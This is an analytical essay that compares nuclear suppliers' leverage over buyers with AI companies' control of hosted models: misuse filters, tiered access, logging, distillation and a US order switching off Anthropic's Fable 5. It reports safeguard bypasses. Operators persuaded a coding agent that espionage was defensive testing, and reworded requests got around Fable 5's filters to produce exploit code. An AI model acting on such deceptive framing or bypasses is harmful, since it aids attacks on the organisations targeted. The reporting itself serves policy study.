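American officials spent the second half of 1975 pressing Seoul to cancel its order for the French plant. South Korea wanted a loan from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, for its second power reactor, Kori-2, and the loan was in doubt as long as the order stood. The Americans also warned that future cooperation on nuclear power was at risk. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor for the Wolsong site, also objected. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

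South Korea's first power reactor did not begin commercial operation until 1978, so a fuel cut-off could not have caused power cuts. The US threat concerned reactors that did not exist yet. South Korea could also have looked for reactors elsewhere, which weakened the threat. France later built two for it at Ulchin.

The military alliance probably explains more of the outcome. About 40,000 American troops remained in South Korea, and no other country could replace them. In 1976 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his Korean counterpart that Washington would review the entire relationship if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. The loan may have mattered mostly as a sign that the Americans were serious.

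Supplier control's clearest achievement was denying South Korea a reprocessing plant. South Korea remained interested in the technology after the French contract ended. In 2004 the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000.

### Taiwan in the 1970s and 1988

Taiwan began its weapons effort after China's first nuclear test in 1964. By 1973 it was running a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, of a type well suited to making plutonium, and its scientists were working on a small reprocessing laboratory. After reports of secret reprocessing, Taiwan promised in September 1976 to stop all such work. American experts who visited the next year weren't reassured. Under US pressure, Taiwan shut the research reactor down for a time and dismantled the laboratory.

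Taiwan's power reactors gave the United States strong leverage. Taiwan was building or planning six of them, all American designs, and depended on American fuel. It would have struggled to find a substitute because most governments no longer recognised it as a state.

Taiwan's American security guarantee then weakened while its dependence on nuclear energy grew. Its defence treaty with the United States ended on 1 January 1980. By the middle of the decade nuclear power supplied about half of its electricity, yet its scientists had resumed weapons-related work. Dependence on foreign fuel evidently wasn't enough to deter them while they expected to keep the work secret.

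In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States with the CIA's help. He had been informing the agency about the programme. The United States demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor permanently, and Taiwan complied that year.

| | What the buyer wanted | What the United States could withhold | Security tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
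| South Korea, 1975–76 | French reprocessing plant | Loan for Kori-2, future reactors | Treaty and about 40,000 troops | Purchase cancelled |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | Its own small reprocessing laboratory | New reactors and their fuel | Treaty that ended in 1980 | Laboratory dismantled, but work resumed |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Plutonium from its research reactor | Fuel for six working reactors | Arms sales, but no treaty | Research reactor closed |

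Taiwan is better evidence than South Korea that energy dependence can help end a weapons programme, because by 1988 Taiwan no longer had a defence treaty with the United States to lose. But energy wasn't its only dependence, since it also needed American arms, which hardly anybody else would sell it. The terms of supply also didn't expose the programme. An informant did, and the United States could use its leverage only once it knew what to demand.

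Miller lists five countries to which other suppliers proposed to export enrichment or reprocessing technology in the 1970s: South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. In every case the United States stopped the export, at least in part, or obtained stronger safeguards. But as Pakistan shows, this can achieve little when a government has another route to weapons material. France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant in 1978, but Pakistan was already developing centrifuges from designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

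### Iran kept enriching

Iran's history suggests that a guaranteed supply of fuel may not persuade a buyer not to enrich. Iran began secret work on centrifuges in 1985, ten years before Russia agreed to complete Bushehr, and later bought designs and parts from Khan's network. Suppliers did block open sales of enrichment technology. In 1995 Russia dropped a plan to sell Iran a centrifuge plant after the United States objected. But Iran went on building its own, and an opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in 2002.

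In 2007, Western officials told reporters that Russia had threatened to withhold the first delivery of fuel for the Bushehr reactor until Iran suspended enrichment, as the UN Security Council demanded. Russia denied this and blamed the delay on late payments. It delivered the fuel that December, although Iran hadn't suspended enrichment. President George W. Bush then argued that Iran no longer needed to enrich uranium. Iran answered that it needed fuel for other reactors it planned to build.

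Iran had some reason to distrust foreign suppliers and to want its own enrichment plant. In the 1970s it lent France a billion dollars and bought an indirect share in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but it received no enriched uranium from the company after the 1979 revolution. The United States also stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

But an enrichment plant built for independence can produce bomb material long before it can fuel a reactor. Bushehr needs about 23 tonnes of new fuel at each refuelling. Suppose that the fuel contains 4% uranium-235, that the leftover uranium contains 0.25%, and that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%. In separative work units, the two jobs compare as follows:

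- one reload for Bushehr = about 134,000 units
- material for one bomb = about 5,800 units
- 134,000 ÷ 5,800 = about 23

A plant that could make only a tenth of Bushehr's yearly fuel could therefore make enough material for two bombs a year. The foreign fuel weakened Iran's excuse for enriching uranium, but it didn't stop Iran from running centrifuges. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the level a power reactor needs.

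Russia also had little to threaten Iran with. Bushehr produced no electricity in 2007, and even now it supplies only about 2% of Iran's. Losing it would be expensive and embarrassing, but Iran could manage, whereas Taiwan could hardly have done without its reactors in 1988.

### The promise the Emirates made

By contrast, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home, and it made that commitment binding in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It also accepted the Additional Protocol. In December 2009 it ordered four large reactors from a South Korean group. Their design used some American technology, so the sale needed American export approval. All four reactors are now running at Barakah.

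The agreement may have changed less than its reputation suggests, because the UAE had no enrichment programme to give up and had already announced that it would not enrich. But because the promise is now binding, other governments could call any later enrichment a breach without first having to debate whether the plant was for peaceful purposes.

Taiwan later accepted the same ban. Cleary writes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that the State Department then seemed to want to disown this success. Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, said she disliked the term "gold standard" because it belittled the other American agreements. This was a practical concern, because every buyer that refused the ban would seem to be getting a substandard deal.

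### What Saudi Arabia would get

The Saudi agreement of 2026 leaves open the possibility of uranium enrichment, which the UAE renounced. After the two-year joint study, the two governments may agree in writing to allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia, at first to no more than 5%. Enrichment up to 20% would require a second study. The United States would not hand over centrifuge designs, according to the Arms Control Association.

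| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a joint study and written agreement |
| Reprocessing of material covered by the agreement | Renounced | Needs US consent |
| Extra inspections | Additional Protocol | Only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
| Room for later change | May renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms | Reportedly free to enrich without the US after ten years if the study opposes it |

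*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report for the ten-year provision. The details may be in one of the secret side letters. If the *Journal*'s report is right, the study can delay Saudi enrichment but can't rule it out.

Inspections are the more immediate weakness. A separate safeguards agreement lets the IAEA visit the shared sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already there. Saudi Arabia's nuclear material elsewhere would stay under its ordinary safeguards. But in a November brief urging senators to vote the deal down, the Arms Control Association objects that inspectors would gain no right to visit undeclared sites, or to see centrifuge research that doesn't involve uranium. They would therefore have much less access to any plant Saudi Arabia built in secret than to the plant Americans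 would already be running.

The association also worries that Saudi Arabia could seize the American-run plant in a quarrel, and that Saudi officials could learn about enrichment from the joint study or from what their own regulator would need to know to license the plant. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

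The Trump administration rejects the criticism. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the agreements uphold the highest standards of safety and nonproliferation. The department expects them to bring American companies billions of dollars in business. In its formal assessment for Congress, the administration acknowledged the crown prince's "concerning public statements", but noted that Saudi Arabia had repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

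Wright's claim about the highest standards is hard to accept, since the UAE's agreement is plainly stricter. A better defence is that the Saudi agreement would last 30 years and keep the United States involved in a programme that Saudi Arabia intends to pursue anyway. That involvement would be useful, especially if American operators really did keep sole control of the centrifuges. But this defence depends on Saudi Arabia having no better offer.

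On 1 December, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey expected a vote within days on their resolution to block the US nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026). Markey called the deal "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". The resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers, and the President could veto it if it did. If it fails, the agreement takes effect without Congress voting to approve it.

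Congress could still intervene after that. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and AGSI expects that the new Congress could make implementation difficult. For example, it could make exports conditional on the Additional Protocol, much as an earlier Congress attached conditions to nuclear exports to China. No joint nuclear work can begin until the IAEA's board approves the special safeguards agreement.

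### Competition over terms

Supporters of the Saudi agreement often argue that if the United States insists on strict terms, Russia or China will sell the same technology with fewer conditions. They are right that there is competition, since Saudi Arabia has invited bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

The argument is weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, although both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. The Arms Control Association points out that Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. A supplier that earns money from fuel has a commercial reason not to help its customers make their own, whatever its views on weapons.

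Suppliers have also agreed on common rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments that dates from the 1970s, has required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities since 1992. A strict seller loses less business if its rivals set the same condition. Once France also required full safeguards, for example, it stopped supplying Tarapur. According to Miller, the group's members in 2017 included all five of the main reactor-supplying countries and 11 of the 12 countries that made fuel for light-water reactors.

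In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have the Additional Protocol in force or suitable regional safeguards. The United States had pushed for this rule, which isn't binding. Critics say that supplying Saudi Arabia without the protocol would break it. Russia or China could then make a similar exception for a friendly country. The UAE could also ask to reopen its own agreement, because another country in its region would have better terms.

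American leverage depends partly on how much nuclear technology the United States still sells. A brief from the Belfer Center at Harvard, which drew on Miller's study, warned that the decline of the US nuclear industry makes it harder to use trade to enforce nonproliferation rules. The Saudi agreement is meant to reverse that decline, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it would largely shut out foreign competitors. But the Arms Control Association cites reporting on a side letter that would let the kingdom turn to foreign companies if they offered better terms. The United States might then have given up its conditions on enrichment without selling any reactors.

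### When control helped

The control suppliers kept was most useful before the buyer had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Refusing to sell one at that stage delayed the buyer by years, as in South Korea. Russia's control over the fuel it supplied to Iran was irrelevant because Iran could already enrich uranium in its own centrifuges.

For a refusal to work, other suppliers also had to hold back. South Korea could not easily replace the French plant, because the countries able to build one were becoming more careful after India's 1974 test. Pakistan got around them by using stolen designs, and a supplier can do little about designs once they have been stolen.

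A threat worked only if the buyer would suffer from losing what the supplier provided and the supplier was willing to carry the threat out. The United States met both conditions with Taiwan in 1988, and an informant had told it what to look for. Russia could have withheld fuel from Iran's Bushehr reactor, but that would have hurt Russia's own business and deprived Iran of very little electricity. Military protection often gave a supplier more influence than the reactor trade did, so a supplier that offers only electricity should expect less influence than the United States had over South Korea.

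Saudi Arabia fits only part of this description. It has no enrichment plant, so outsiders could still deny it one. But it also has no power reactor, so nobody can threaten to cut off its fuel. The joint study would end in about two years, while the UAE's first reactor took eight years from the start of construction to grid connection. Depending on what the study recommends and how quickly each project moves, Saudi Arabia could have centrifuges on its territory before it generates any nuclear electricity.

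## Running the model for the buyer

An AI supplier that hosts its model can keep the weights at home and still sell access to customers almost anywhere. Reactor exporters kept control best when the buyer had no enrichment or reprocessing plant of its own, and a supplier that hosts its model starts from a similar position because the buyer doesn't hold the weights. The supplier can also check every request before answering it. How much misuse this prevents depends on what the supplier can learn from a request and how much the buyer is willing to let it see.

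### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company in Portugal wants to find weaknesses in the company's billing software. She asks Claude Fable 5, a model that the American developer Anthropic released in June 2026.

| Step | What the supplier can see | What the buyer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Email address, payment details, network address | Who and where it is |
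| The model's own refusal | The conversation so far | The task, and often the reason for it |
| Misuse filter | The same text | Nothing more |
| Logging | Weeks of requests and answers | Any confidential material in them |
| Review | Stored text and links to other accounts | The same material, now to the supplier's staff |
| Suspension | Whether the same people come back | Proof of honest use, if it appeals |

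The first step matters because Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) rules out commercial sales in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore needs to know both where a customer is and who owns it. An email address and a network address are weak evidence of either. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, described in *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) how it banned accounts that probably belonged to people in China, who had used VPNs, which are commonly used to hide a user's location.

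Export law complicates running the model for the buyer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the company running the model is probably the legal exporter of its answers, even if a user tricked the model into giving them. According to the article, sending technical information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while sending the same information to a Russian in Russia may be illegal.

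Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model usually has only the information the user gives it. An engineer who wants to repair the billing software and a criminal who wants to break into it may type the same request.

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When one detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user got a notice. The Portuguese engineer would probably have got help from the weaker model.

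At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even so, most of the people who trip a filter are likely to be honest. Suppose that the filters trip in 4% of a million sessions, that 100 of the million are malicious, and that the filters catch 95 of those:

- 4% of 1,000,000 = 40,000 sessions that trip a filter
- 40,000 ÷ 95 = about 421, so roughly one in 420 of them is malicious

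Anthropic couldn't sensibly ban all 40,000 users. Giving them a weaker answer costs an honest user something, but much less than losing the account.

Some misuse becomes visible only over several conversations. Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software one day, and later about remote access or what security tools can detect. To catch such patterns, Anthropic began keeping all requests and answers on Fable 5 for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on them and to record every time an employee looked at them.

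*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 that shows how review and suspension work. A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on a virus. The application described civilian scientists, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator had access again within days.

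### One model, two levels of access

Filters that obstruct criminals also obstruct people who defend networks or develop medicines, so Anthropic sells access on two sets of terms. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the current versions in November, explains that the two are the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos.

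A user approved for one field doesn't have to get access in the other. At the launch in June, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for a small group of network defenders. It planned a separate programme that would lift the biology and chemistry filters for biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones.

Approval makes a big difference for some buyers because the filters affected customers unevenly. Although the average was under 5%, in June the filters sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A biology laboratory without approval would have paid for Fable 5 and received most of its answers from Opus 4.8, while a law firm might never have noticed the filters.

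Anthropic concluded that filters alone were not enough in biology, and that it could safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it had vetted. Two of its case studies concern researchers redesigning toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. The filters let most of this work through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of mass harm.

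American consent rights over reprocessing developed in a similar way. Japan at first had to ask for Washington's consent to each shipment of spent fuel, and later got consent in advance. Each request from a Fable user is checked, while a Mythos customer has something closer to advance consent for its field. With Japan's advance consent and with Mythos, the supplier relies on its judgement of the customer instead of judging each use.

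That judgement can fail if somebody steals the customer's credentials. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters stole keys that companies used to reach AI services, and used one of the keys to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. A key to Mythos would be worth more to such thieves than an ordinary one.

Vetting also excludes harmless users. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A supplier that refused all such institutions would stop much more civilian science than weapons work.

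Foreign buyers have another reason to worry about tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that its programme for network defenders expanded to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, so foreign organisations can get access. But Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects the US government to influence who gets which version, and close allies such as Japan and Britain to bargain for better models and shorter delays. The article also points out that a host can change what a model does after the customer has come to rely on it, whereas a fighter aircraft stays largely as delivered.

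### What the host caught, and when

The best-known test of these safeguards came before Fable existed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the operators persuaded the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The model then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and stopped the accounts, but the group had already attacked its targets and broken into a few of them.

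The host discovered the attack, which no one could have counted on if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. But by the "timely warning" standard that American law applies to reprocessing, it came too late for the organisations already broken into.

Later attacks left even less time. In one breach, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole data in bulk within hours of first getting access. In another, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A 30-day log can help investigators work out what happened and recognise the same attackers next time, but to prevent a three-hour attack, the supplier has to block it automatically while it is happening.

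Some evidence suggests that the newer filters can do this. Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and apart from one case of copying, none of it involved Fable or Mythos. One researcher planning experiments with a dangerous virus exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters blocked that work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weak models had helped mainly with clerical work, data analysis and study design.

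Outsiders also spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards by finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. None succeeded, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak for the filters eventually, and that the company aims to make one expensive and detect its use quickly.

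A host sees much less of what a customer is doing if it has promised not to read the customer's data. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Because of its privacy commitments, it did not read the unit's data. It relied on its own business records and acknowledged that the journalists had sources it could not use.

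Microsoft owned the computers and could withdraw the services whenever it chose, but it needed reporters to tell it that it had a reason to. Similarly, the United States had plenty of leverage over Taiwan in 1988 but needed an informant to know what to demand.

### Copying a model through its answers

A buyer can also use a hosted model to build a rival through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Suppliers object when a competitor distills theirs, partly because the copy is unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

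Anthropic made two large disclosures in the first half of 2026. The first, in February, was about three Chinese laboratories. The second, in June, was a letter to two US senators about operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

| Laboratory | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 24,000 for the first three together | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | | Over 3.4 million |
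| MiniMax | | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |

The sources differ slightly on the last number of accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* has almost 25,000, and Lawfare has more than 25,000. Both date the campaign from 22 April to 5 June, which is 45 days:

- 28.8 million ÷ 45 = 640,000 exchanges a day
- 640,000 ÷ 25,000 = about 26 exchanges per account a day

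The campaign was enormous, but an average account in it would not have stood out by volume, since a busy office worker could easily send 26 requests a day. Anthropic finds such campaigns by comparing many accounts and looking for repetitive requests aimed at the same few abilities. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

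Other companies have had the same trouble. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July. Without breaking into the company's systems, its operators extracted reasoning that OpenAI withholds from its models' final answers.

It is harder to establish how much the copying achieves. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of copying American models in this way and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the published figures don't measure how important the practice is to China's AI industry as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much effort went into copying a model, but it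 doesn't measure how well the copy works.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can copy from another company's model and how capable the result is. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the copying must have taken weeks at most. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance.

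Distillation may have helped Moonshot, but it did not give the company an equal model. The partial copy still matters because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and neither Moonshot nor Anthropic can recall it now that its weights are open.

The closest parallel to distillation in the reactor trade is reprocessing. In both, the buyer takes something the supplier willingly delivered and extracts from it what the supplier didn't want the buyer to have. Suppliers in both trades forbid this, as Anthropic does in its terms of service. But reprocessing needs a special plant and fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, while distillation needs computing power and ordinary-looking text.

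The agencies recommend that AI companies subtly change their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. That could work, but a supplier might suspect an honest customer, who would then get worse answers without knowing it. Fable 5's users at least learned when the weaker model had replied.

### The buyer's secrets

Closer checking requires more of the buyer's information. Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't let an outside company keep their requests, because regulators or clients forbid it. Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular, and said in a risk report quoted by Axios that the rule could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt the same rule.

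OpenAI did not follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across several conversations without showing their content to staff. Anthropic responded the next month with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a similar system it designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks.

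| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | With Anthropic | In the customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption key |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only its type and severity |
| Who can read the flagged text | Anthropic's staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

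Anthropic's new system suits a bank that fears thieves will steal its credentials, because the bank wants to catch them and its own staff may legally read the records. But the bank has to do more of the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the bank now has to find people to deal with the alerts.

The system is much less suitable when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer receives the alert. An intelligence agency that used a hosted model for break-ins would be unlikely to report itself. OpenAI's version handles this better, because the company learns what type of activity raised the alert and can restrict the account. But its staff can't read the text to check the alert unless the customer shares it. An honest customer may therefore have to give up some privacy to overturn a mistaken decision.

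People have already misused private channels. The virus research platform that Anthropic investigated in May used a service that kept no records, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans. Yet when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, its new system was not ready, so it let some vetted security customers, who are among those with the fewest filters, keep their existing no-retention terms in the meantime.

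A foreign buyer may also worry about the supplier's government. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw no-retention terms from a particular customer after written notice. It would then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs, which no person would review "unless required by applicable law". A foreign ministry in Europe or Asia would probably assume this means American law.

These systems limit who stores and reads the text afterwards, but the model still has to process it on the host's machines. A buyer that won't let its text leave the country therefore needs a model running in a data centre there.

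### Compared with a foreign-owned reactor

The supplier of a hosted model sells the output and keeps the model, much as the supplier at Akkuyu sells electricity and keeps the reactor. But a large enough collection of a model's answers can help someone build another model, a risk that selling electricity doesn't carry.

A single answer can also be dangerous. Just Security describes tests in which models from four leading American developers answered plain questions about military equipment. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably fall under US arms export controls. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate.

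The other large difference is location. The reactors are in Turkey, where a regulator can shut them down and police could seize them. Portugal could block a hosted model or fine the company that sells it, but the model runs abroad, so Portugal has no plant to inspect or take over. A country that gets its AI this way lacks much of the leverage that Turkey has over Rosatom.

The AI supplier also has less to lose from a quarrel. An idle reactor at Akkuyu would cost Rosatom about 68 million dollars a month in guaranteed sales. Anthropic charges 40 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of Fable 5.2's output. Counting output alone, a customer would have to buy 1.7 trillion tokens a month for its loss to cost Anthropic as much. Even then, Anthropic could sell the freed computing power to someone else, while Rosatom can't move a reactor to another customer.

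Like Rosatom at Akkuyu, an AI host can't see what the buyer does elsewhere. The operator of the virus research platform modified it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies, much as Iraq turned to enrichment after it lost its reactor. Anthropic learned of the change only because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code.

The supplier's own government usually has the most power over a hosted model. In June 2026, for example, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including foreign customers.

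## Switching off access to a hosted model

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

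Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. It already refused customers in some countries, which required knowing only where they were and who owned them, but the new rule depended on citizenship. A Canadian working in Boston on a temporary visa couldn't use Fable, while an American in Toronto could. An ordinary account doesn't show the user's nationality, and the company had no reliable way to check it in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

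The direct damage was probably modest, because customers had had access to Fable for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the new models through another company's cloud lost access at the same time. Much of the alarm that followed was about what the US government could do next time to a model that people had relied on for a year.

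### From the first letter to the last

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified weaknesses in software despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

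Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

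Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order prevented very little misuse, because an attacker could have got the same help from several other models, including a Chinese one that Lutnick had no power to switch off.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed off, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Foreign defenders had to wait, even though Anthropic had already given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions across 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models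 further strains alliances* (2026).

Four days later Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so some control remained after the order ended.

### What the government hasn't explained

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, and what it would take to lift the order.

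Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, answered a few such questions at a hearing in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that no other department had reviewed it because none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The evidence behind that assessment is still not public.

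It is also unclear why the government relented. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for testing them, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Any of these may have persuaded the government, or it may have worried about the harm to American business. A foreign buyer therefore can't tell what would trigger or end another order.

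### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, don't have to agree to it. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

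But the letter can require a licence only for something the law lets Commerce control, and it isn't clear that using a model over a network qualifies. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| Object of control | What a foreign user receives | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, because they stay on Anthropic's servers | A control would reach only foreign employees who handle them |
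| Particular answers | Text that may help build or use a controlled item | Most answers are harmless |
| Access to the model | The ability to send requests | BIS has not usually treated remote use of software as an export |

Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. Individual answers could also count as exports, because information about a controlled weapon can be an export even if a model wrote it. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer.

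Past practice weakens the case that the government can already control remote access. BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that companies took to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explains that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill, still pending at the end of June, would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

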